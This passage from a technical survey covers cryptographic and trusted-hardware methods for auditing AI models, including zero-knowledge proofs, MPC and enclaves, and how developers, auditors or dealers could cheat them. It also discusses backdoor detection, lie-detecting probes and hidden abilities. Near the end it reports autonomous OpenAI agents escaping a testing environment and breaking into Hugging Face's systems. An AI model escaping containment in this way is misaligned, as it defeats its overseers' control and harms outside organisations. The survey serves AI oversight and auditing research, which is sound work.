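A common defence is to attach a secret tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a key, which is also split into shares so that neither party knows it. If the key is 12, the tag for 850 is 12 × 850, or 193 modulo 10,007, and the tag for 900 is 793. To pass off 900 as the score, the developer would have to raise its share of the tag by 600, which it can't work out without the key. A guess would have a 1 in 10,007 chance of success, and real protocols make the chance much smaller by using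 larger numbers.

Tags double the number of shares the parties must process. The parties must also check their multiplication triples, usually by using up some to test others. If protection against malicious parties only doubled the size of SIGMA's keys, a single question to a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 840 gigabytes of keys.

Published speeds often don't show these differences. In 1,422 of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in the survey, the two systems differ in which parties take part or how those parties may behave. In five of the 62 papers, the reported improvement came mainly from weaker assumptions. Das and colleagues also mention designs that avoid cryptography by shuffling the weights or splitting the model between machines. Researchers have recovered weights from shuffled models and questions from the intermediate values of split models.

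A proof that allows for a malicious developer may still leave out some ways of cheating. Song trusts neither the provider nor the hardware manufacturer, but excludes some elaborate attacks. In one, a developer sets the intermediate values for most of the prompt to zero from an early layer onwards. In an 80-layer model, doing this after the sixth layer would avoid about 70% of the work of reading the prompt. By Song's estimate, only about 4% of the work might count as wrong, far below the default limit of 50%. Song considers this attack unlikely in a commercial service, and nobody has measured how it would affect the answers. An auditor should take it more seriously, since a developer under audit may care more about the result than about saving money.

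The auditor could also misbehave. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* assumes a malicious developer and an auditor who follows the protocol but is curious about the weights. A malicious auditor might choose challenges to learn more, instead of sending random ones. The paper's protocol withstands this if its proof system does. A non-interactive proof system can, because a hash supplies the challenges instead of the auditor.

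Non-interactive proofs also protect the public from a dishonest auditor. In an interactive proof, only the auditor knows that the challenges were random, so everyone else has to trust the auditor about the result. Anyone can check a non-interactive proof against the published commitment and questions. If the questions remain confidential, the public still has to trust that the auditor chose fair ones.

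### Who could act as the helper or dealer

SIGMA's dealer could learn one side's secrets by colluding with the other side, and in PUMA any two of the three parties together hold enough shares to reconstruct everything.

No calculation can show that two organisations haven't shared their secrets with each other, so the auditor and the developer have to judge each candidate's motives. A rival AI company would have the expertise to act as dealer, but also a strong reason to want the weights. A consultancy that depends on developers for its income might favour the developer, and a government institute might favour the auditor. A university or standards laboratory with no stake in the result would be a better choice. Two such institutions could generate the keys jointly under MPC. This would be slower, but nobody could learn the secrets unless both institutions broke the agreement. The machines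 also need separate administrators. If the developer and the helper rent theirs from the same cloud company, one employee there might be able to read both sets of shares.

A dealer could also distort the result by supplying incorrect keys. The parties can guard against this by asking for extra sets, opening some at random and discarding those they open. If 10% of the sets are wrong, opening 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong set. For a 13-billion-parameter model, each set takes 419 gigabytes, so the check would use up about 12 terabytes of keys. The check doesn't stop the developer or the auditor from misusing correct keys.

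### Setup secrets and hard problems

Some proof systems depend on a secret that nobody should know. The type of commitment that ezkl uses is the value of the developer's polynomial *f* at a secret number *τ*, concealed in a point on an elliptic curve. To prove that *f*(*z*) = *v* for another number *z*, the developer supplies (*f*(*τ*) − *v*) / (*τ* − *z*), concealed in the same way. Without knowing *τ*, the developer can produce this only if *f*(*x*) − *v* is divisible by *x* − *z*, which is true only when *f*(*z*) = *v*. A developer who knew *τ* could do the division for any *v* and so prove false statements.

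In a setup ceremony, each participant multiplies *τ* by a random number and then destroys that number. The participants could learn *τ* only by pooling all their numbers, so an auditor that takes part and destroys its own number doesn't have to trust the others. Groth16, the proof system behind snarkjs, requires a new ceremony for each circuit, the set of equations that expresses a particular computation. Hash-based systems avoid the ceremony, and so does the framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025).

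All these systems also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. The correctness of a result depends on this assumption only until the auditor has checked the proof. If someone builds a quantum computer in 2040 that breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a score verified in 2026 will still be correct. To protect a secret, the assumption has to hold for as long as the secret is valuable, because a developer could store encrypted questions for years and decrypt them once the encryption can be broken.

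Making a proof non-interactive adds an assumption about the hash function. Research in 2025 showed that the standard method, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, can fail for some proof systems when the program being proved can itself compute the hash. Designers responded by restricting the choice of program or using hashes too complex for the program to compute.

### Missing checks and faulty programs

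A sound protocol gives no protection if the circuit omits a necessary condition, such as the range check on the remainder in a rounding step. Each check adds proving time, so designers are tempted to remove those that look unnecessary.

*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why removing redundant checks is risky. Suppose a circuit requires that *x* + *y* = 10 and that both numbers lie between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because it follows from the other one and the sum. But if a designer removes both, a prover working modulo 101 can use the out-of-range values *x* = 60 and *y* = 51, because their sum, 111, equals 10 modulo 101. Checks that justify each other may also be many layers apart, so inspecting one layer at a time can miss the problem.

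Their tool removes a condition only if the remaining ones still imply it, and it rejects circular justifications. On circuits from ezkl and the older toolkit zkml, it removed 25.5% of the conditions on average and 48.7% at most, and proving time fell by 33.4% on average and 72.8% at most. Earlier optimisation tools removed at most 0.4% of the conditions. Xue and colleagues note that missing conditions in other zero-knowledge systems have let attackers forge transactions. An auditor would struggle to notice such an attack because a forged proof passes the same verifier as an honest one.

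To test Sable, Solberg tried to forge proofs by changing every message of a proof in turn, substituting different weights and using several arithmetic tricks. In one forgery, a number in the normalization step wrapped around the field. The verifier rejected this forgery, but accepted it when Solberg removed one bound from both the prover and the verifier.

The auditor must also check that the proof is about the agreed computation. Besides the weights, a proved model has scales, biases and lookup tables, which the developer must not be free to choose. Solberg therefore requires verifiers to get a hash of these constants from a trusted registry or recompute it from an open model. Sable's soundness also assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this bound for an open model, but a developer with closed weights would have to prove the bound once for each release.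 The auditor should also convert the text into tokens itself and insist on seeing the complete sequence, so the developer can't add a hidden prompt.

FlashProve's Lean statements still need manual review, and Pogorelec mentions that the system comes with an interactive visualizer for this purpose. The history of SP1 Hypercube, a system that proves the execution of ordinary computer programs, shows why such reviews matter. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct, announced a project with Nethermind Security to verify the system's core circuits in Lean. Gunton later wrote on an Ethereum Foundation site that this work established strong security properties for parts of the system, but also described known limits and further gaps that had only recently been found.

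The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one that let a false proof pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Song's 28 Lean modules use version 4.29.1, which has the bug. An auditor who relies on these modules should recheck them in a corrected version, although the bug is not evidence that they contain an error.

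### What the auditor can learn about the model

Private-inference systems usually hide the weights but not the architecture, the dimensions of the matrices or the length of the text. Most proof systems for neural networks also require the auditor to know the architecture. Song aims to hide the number of layers and their width too, but the current version reveals the model's approximate dimensions and leaves hiding the type of architecture to future work.

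A model's answers reveal something about its weights however well the protocol works. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, calculates its scores for 152,064 possible tokens by multiplying a vector of 5,120 numbers by a matrix. If an auditor collects the full list of scores for more than 5,120 prompts, the additional lists will be linear combinations of earlier ones, apart from rounding. The auditor can therefore work out the width of the hidden layers. An auditor could also use a large collection of answers to train an imitation of the model.

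The developer can limit this leakage by revealing less. At 16 bits per score, the complete list for one token takes about 304 kilobytes. The number of correct answers on a 1,000-question test has only 1,001 possible values, so it carries less than 10 bits of information. The developer can prove that number without disclosing the individual answers, but the auditor then can't examine the mistakes.

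A proof without zero knowledge leaks much more. Each Sable proof reveals four encoded numbers at each of 153 random places in every column of weights. The encoding of a column of about eight million weights has twice as many numbers, and any half of them are enough to reconstruct the weights. After *T* proofs, the auditor has collected an expected fraction 1 − *e*^(−153*T*/2²²) of the encoding, which reaches one-half at about 19,000 proofs. A 10,000-question test with a separate proof for each answer would reveal 31% of it, and a second test of the same size would reveal enough to recover the column. Sable's proofs also expose some of the intermediate values. If a developer combined texts from several clients in one proof, each client would need all the texts to check it.

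Adding zero knowledge need not make proving much slower. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from Succinct that adds it to hash-based proof systems with about 3% more proving work. Dalal used Claude to write the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, but doesn't consider this a substitute for thorough peer review. Sable belongs to the same broad family of proof systems, but Solberg cautions that hiding the weights in its layer-by-layer design would need a separate security analysis.

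A missing proof can also leak information. If a prover sometimes fails because floating-point and integer results disagree, the failures depend on hidden intermediate values, so an auditor who records which questions produce no proof will gradually learn something about them. Song points out that any failure rate above zero eventually lets an observer tell two secret models apart. The design therefore aims for an honest prover to fail less than once in a million attempts, and tries to keep proof size and delivery time independent of the secrets.

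### Combining the tools

An auditor who wants to keep the questions secret and guard against a dishonest developer needs a private computation linked to the weights the developer committed to. Hashing billions of weights under MPC would be slow, but the parties can instead treat the weights as coefficients of a polynomial and check its value at a random point. Suppose the weights are 5 and 3, and the developer commits to the polynomial 40 + 5*x* + 3*x*², where 40 is a random mask. After the developer has secret-shared these numbers, the auditor draws *x* = 7. Each party can calculate its share of the polynomial's value without sending any messages, and the shares add up to 222, or 20 modulo 101. The developer then proves that the committed polynomial also has the value 20 at that point. If the developer had secret-shared a weight of 6 instead of 5, the shared calculation would have given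 27. The mask keeps the value 20 from revealing anything about the weights.

This check multiplies each weight once, while a forward pass on 128 tokens uses it 128 times. The check needs shares modulo the same prime as the commitment. SIGMA computes modulo a power of two, so it would have to convert its shares.

Protecting the forward pass itself takes more computation. The parties could use tags, or each could prove in zero knowledge that every message it sends follows from its committed data. Either method would lengthen a SIGMA run, which already takes thousands of times as long as an ordinary one. Das and colleagues found that most demonstrations use two semi-honest parties and models about the size of BERT, so there is little evidence of how long a fully protected audit of a large language model would take.

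Checking only a sample of the answers, as in the spot check on encrypted questions described earlier, takes much less computation. It needs no helper and does not assume that the developer is honest, but the auditor cannot reuse the questions it reveals. Pal and colleagues propose a verification method for private inference that works with either MPC or homomorphic encryption, although the possible attacks depend on which one the parties choose.

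Inference can be made both private and verifiable much faster when the model's weights are public. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) splits each question between two servers, either of which may be malicious as long as they do not collude. The client checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, and each server does no more work than it would to run the model normally. A client can use Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters while storing only 179 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes to run the model locally. An auditor without enough hardware could rent the servers from two competing cloud companies. The method doesn't help with closed models, because it protects the questions but not the weights.

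If several organisations, such as hospitals, train a model together under MPC and each holds only a share of the weights, none of them can produce a proof alone. They could commit to their shares and run the audit under MPC as well, using the random-point check to link it to the trained model. The auditor should take part in that computation or require a proof of its result, since otherwise the organisations could agree to report a false score.

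The table compares the main systems. Its second column lists parties that can deviate from the protocol without getting a false result accepted, within each system's stated limits. The last column omits the result and the architecture.

| System | Who may cheat | Who must not collude | What else leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | The bank | No such requirement | The number of walls searched |
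| OATH | The bank or a customer | The bank, its customers and the auditor | The size of each group |
| zkLLM and FlashProve | The developer | No such requirement | The questions, to the developer |
| Sable | The developer | No such requirement | The questions, to the developer; the weights, after about 19,000 proofs |
| Song's spot checks | The developer, except for errors below the limit | No such requirement | The questions, to the developer |
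| SIGMA | Nobody | The dealer and either party | The length of each question |
| PUMA | Nobody | Any two of the three parties | The length of each question |
| BumbleBee | Nobody | No such requirement | The length of each question |
| Themis | Nobody | No such requirement | The length of each question; the weights are public |
| Two-server protocol for open models | Either server | The two servers | The weights are public |

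## Which audit questions can be answered today, and at what cost

In late 2026, a developer can prove which one-letter answers its model gives to 1,000 questions in less than three hours on one graphics processor. Keeping the questions secret from the developer takes at least ten times as much processor time, even with a much smaller model and much shorter questions. Cryptographic methods still cannot answer some of the audit questions that matter most for safety.

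### The cost of 1,000 questions

The table estimates how long the same test takes with one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, and with 500-token answers. Each estimate is scaled up from the time for a single question or token, and assumes that the developer has already committed to its weights if the method requires it.

| Method | Model | Tokens per question | One-token answers | 500-token answers |
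|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | 2.6 H100-hours | 53 H100-days |
| Sable (open weights only) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 including the answer | 26 GPU-hours | 26 GPU-hours |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3, 8 billion | 128 | 26 H100-hours | – |
| Themis | Llama 3, 8 billion | 128 | 4.2 H100-days | – |
| SIGMA, keys ready in advance | Llama 2, 13 billion | 128 | 10.6 hours | 220 days |
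| SIGMA, including keys | Llama 2, 13 billion | 128 | 5 days | 6.9 years |

The test settings differ. FlashProve's questions are eight times as long as those for the encrypted systems, and its model uses about twice as many parameters per token as Llama 3. Per parameter and token, TurboFHE takes about 165 times as much H100 time as FlashProve, and Themis about 640 times as much. SIGMA ran on an older processor at each party, with a fast network between the parties. It uses up 419 terabytes of keys in the one-token test and about 210 petabytes for the written answers. Its figures for written answers assume a fresh pass over 128 tokens for every new token. These figures would be higher for longer texts and lower if SIGMA reused earlier results.

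If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the one-token test costs about $8 with FlashProve and $80 with TurboFHE. Money is therefore no longer the main obstacle to a secret multiple-choice test of an 8-billion-parameter model, even though the encrypted run takes thousands of times the processor time of an ordinary one. The bigger obstacles are that leading models are far larger and that the auditor has to trust the developer to follow the protocol.

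Written answers multiply FlashProve's proving time by 500 in its default mode, and the proofs would fill 9.4 terabytes. Its optional, looser check of whole replies might reduce the time to hours. Sable costs the same for both tests because one proof covers the complete reply, so 1,000 written answers cost $64. Solberg reports that proving four texts of 4,096 tokens together takes 253 seconds, which would reduce the total for 1,000 answers to about 18 hours and $44. A developer with closed weights can't use Sable, so cheap exact proofs of written answers are available only for open models.

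Written answers to secret questions take far more computing time. At Cachemir's estimated speed, generating 1,000 encrypted answers of 500 tokens each would take a year and a half on one A100. Belfort's Bel-0 is much faster, but its length limit leaves room for only 385 tokens after a 128-token question. Generating 1,000 answers of that length would take its eight B200s 53 hours, or 18 days of processor time, not counting the time to read the questions. PUMA, the three-party MPC system, would take about 2.6 years to generate 1,000 answers of 500 tokens.

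An auditor who lacks the hardware to run an open model has a cheaper option than any of these. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a rented server multiplies the matrices and the auditor's own computer does everything else. The auditor checks each product with a random vector, much as in the earlier matrix example, but most of the vector's entries are zero, so the check takes little computation. On its own, such a vector would usually miss a single wrong number, so the system prepares an encoded copy of the public weights, which spreads any error over many positions.

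With this method, a desktop computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics processor received 24 to 33 verified tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens take four to six hours. The server does almost no extra work, and perplexity changed by 0.2%. The server sees the questions in this mode. A private mode hides them, but it exchanges messages for every matrix product and therefore needs a very fast connection.

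### Eleven audit questions

The verdicts below apply to closed models unless marked otherwise in the table. "Largest model" means the model with the most parameters on which researchers have demonstrated the method.

| Audit question | Method | Largest model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model score on a benchmark? | Zero-knowledge proof of each answer | 400 billion (FlashProve) | Yes, for short questions |
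| Do customers get the weights that the auditor tested? | Proofs for a sample of replies | 400 billion (FlashProve); 0.6 billion for ordinary floating-point service (Song) | Yes, if the developer serves the integer model |
| What probability does the model give a text, and has it memorized the text? | Proof of the loss | 13 billion (zkLLM) | Probability: yes. Memorization: only as a comparison with similar texts |
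| How large is the fairness gap? | OATH or FairZK | 47 million (FairZK) | Yes, for small classifiers |
| Did the training data include a certain item? | Proof of training and a search of the data | A compact image classifier (ZkAudit) | Only for small datasets, and only for the data the developer committed |
| Did the developer follow the stated training procedure? | Proof of each training step | 13 billion for fine-tuning (zkLoRA); about 10 million for full training | Modest fine-tuning: yes. Pretraining: no |
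| How does the model do on a secret test? | MPC or homomorphic encryption | 13 billion (SIGMA) | Short answers only, from a developer who follows the protocol |
| What do internal probes and gradients show? | Proof of a forward or backward pass | 13 billion for a backward pass (zkLoRA) | Possible in principle for a fixed probe |
| Can fine-tuning bring out hidden abilities? | Proof of fine-tuning, then of a test | 13 billion, for single steps | Not yet at a useful scale |
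| How does the model behave in long tasks with tools? | Proof of the full transcript | 32 billion, up to 16,384 tokens, open weights (Sable) | No |
| Is the model free of backdoors? | None | None | No |

An auditor answering the fairness question loses little by not seeing the weights. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with different demographic parity gaps. They then trained other networks, called probes, to estimate each gap from varying amounts of information. Extra queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' hidden layers did.

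In their second experiment, by contrast, access to the hidden layers was decisive. The probe had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem without that access, because a response to the wrong input fails verification. For audits that need only honest answers, proofs can therefore replace much of the access that developers are reluctant to give.

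Audits of training data still lack a guarantee that the committed data are complete. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses a narrower claim for language models, that a developer trained on a particular authorized dataset.

### Why the hard questions are hard

Skilled testers choose each question after reading the previous answer. Zero-knowledge proofs allow this, because the developer can answer immediately and prove the answers later in batches. If the tester waited for a proof after every question, 1,000 questions would need 16.3 hours of proving with FlashProve, instead of 2.6 hours in batches. A developer could temporarily mislead the tester with a false answer, but could not prove it later.

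This shortcut doesn't work for secret questions, because the slow part is producing the answer. Adaptive questions are also harder to batch. According to Das and colleagues, NEXUS averages 52 seconds per token when it processes 32 questions together, but takes about 28 minutes per token for a single question. A tester could run 32 separate conversations at once, but each would advance by one token roughly every half hour.

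Adaptive testing also changes what the auditor can conclude. If the tester finds a dangerous answer, one proof is enough to show that the model gave it. If the tester finds none, the formulas for random samples don't apply, because the tester chose the questions deliberately. How much the auditor can conclude then depends on the tester's skill, which no proof can measure.

Attention makes long agent tasks slow to prove. For Sable, it takes about half of the proving work at 16,384 tokens. If that half grows with the square of the length and the rest grows linearly, proving a transcript of 131,072 tokens would take about four hours and cost roughly $10 at the same rental price. Memory is the immediate obstacle, since the 16,384-token text already fills 72 of the processor's 96 gigabytes. Solberg suggests that models whose layers mostly attend only to nearby tokens would avoid much of the attention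 work. The auditor also has to know that the tool results in the transcript are genuine, which it can ensure by running the tools itself and sending the results to the model.

Tests that look inside the model are harder to specify in advance. Tlaie and Farrell sort evaluation methods by the access they need. Trying to provoke bad answers requires only sending questions and reading replies. Sparse autoencoders require the model's activations, which they break into features that people can interpret. Some searches for backdoors require gradients.

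A developer could prove a fixed probe's output along with the model's forward pass using almost no extra computation, since the forward pass already produces the activations the probe reads. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues used probes with at most 30,000 parameters to detect lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the benefit of internal access came from the first hidden layer the probe could see. But the probe must be trained first, which took 100 to 3,000 labelled responses per model. If the auditor sees the activations for those responses, it learns much more about the model than the probe's score would reveal. If the developer trains the probe, the auditor has to verify that training too. A probe may also fail on kinds of lies missing from its training data, and in these experiments deeper access did not always help with them.

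Computing gradients requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass, and fine-tuning repeats both many times. An auditor might want to know whether fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of dangerous chemistry would restore an ability that safety training had suppressed. At zkLoRA's speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, with one step per example, the proof would take about nine days on one A100. If the ability didn't return, the auditor would want to try other examples and settings, and each attempt would take as long to prove. The developer would also see the dangerous examples.

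Some properties, such as "honest" or "safe to release", have no scoring rule that everyone would accept as a definition. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) groups safety benchmarks by how they are scored. A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but a toxicity test needs a trained classifier, and some writing tests need another language model as judge. If the auditor can see the answers that were proved to come from the model, they can score them by hand. If the answers must stay hidden, the proof has to include the judge as a second model, and it shows only what score the judge gave.

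The absence of a backdoor is easier to define, but it is a claim about every possible input. The 2022 proof that undetectable backdoors exist means that no number of queries can establish that a model has none.

### Trusted hardware as the alternative

A trusted execution environment can run almost any test that fits in its memory, including gradients, fine-tuning and long agent tasks, while hiding the questions and the weights. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the chip first attests which program it has loaded. The developer then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. The program releases one overall result, and the chip signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model and the test. Customers can later check that the model they are using has the same hash.

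The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processor cores at Amazon, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The 16-bit model, run without the protection on a graphics processor, produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the prototype was about 48 times as expensive. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the comparison between unprotected processor cores and the graphics processor. Writing 1,000 answers of 500 tokens with the prototype would still cost only $29 and take about three days, with both the questions and the weights secret. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model 58.9%, so a test on trusted hardware can have a fidelity gap too.

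Graphics processors with the same kind of protection remove most of this overhead, so the 1,000-question test on Llama 4 Maverick would take about two minutes of processor time if the protected hardware could hold the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current implementations as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models because their weights take up several terabytes.

Besides trusting the chip's manufacturer, the auditor has to consider physical attacks, especially when the developer owns the building, because the party with a motive to cheat then has access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers. Agreement between them would make the result more credible, but a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the weights or the test. A flaw discovered later can also cast doubt on past results, whereas a proof the auditor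 has checked doesn't depend on the machine that made it. Trusted hardware is more practical for secret tests of large models, but a zero-knowledge proof is better when the result has to convince people who trust neither the developer nor its suppliers.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried out such an arrangement with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic in 2024. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, of which moving the files and running the model took only 71 seconds. The approval process could become a greater burden with real secrets. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing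 Technologies*, note that Anthropic could read the evaluation code, though not the dataset, and that the model's owner could refuse any computation. Cryptographic audits depend just as much on the developer's cooperation. Beers and Toner propose legislation for cases in which a company declines important research.

### Real use, and what reformers say about readiness

By early December 2026, no regulator or frontier developer had publicly reported a decision based on a cryptographic audit. The closest cases used other forms of protection. In 2023, researchers studied the video platform Dailymotion through OpenMined's software, which ran their code on the company's private data without showing them the data. According to Beers and Toner, the researchers found that the platform's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The audit examined a working system,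 but the researchers had to trust that Dailymotion had supplied the right data. The November 2026 pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relied on trusted hardware.

Audits after serious incidents still depend on people and contracts. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Proofs of inference might have shown that the logged actions came from a particular model, but the investigators would still have needed permission to query it.

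In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's own statements. They call the top two levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. To reach that level, they recommend funding research and running early pilots with leading developers.

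*AViD Workshop 2026*, which describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, similarly concludes that many of the methods were not ready for use at scale, but that recent advances were making stronger assurance technically feasible. The participants were most optimistic about proving which version of a model is running, because it seemed both achievable and commercially useful. Anthropic had already committed to a prototype, and it released FlashProve less than six months later. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check whether developers comply with future rules on the pace of AI development. Such rules would probably have to cover training as well as use, but nobody can yet prove the pretraining of a large language model.
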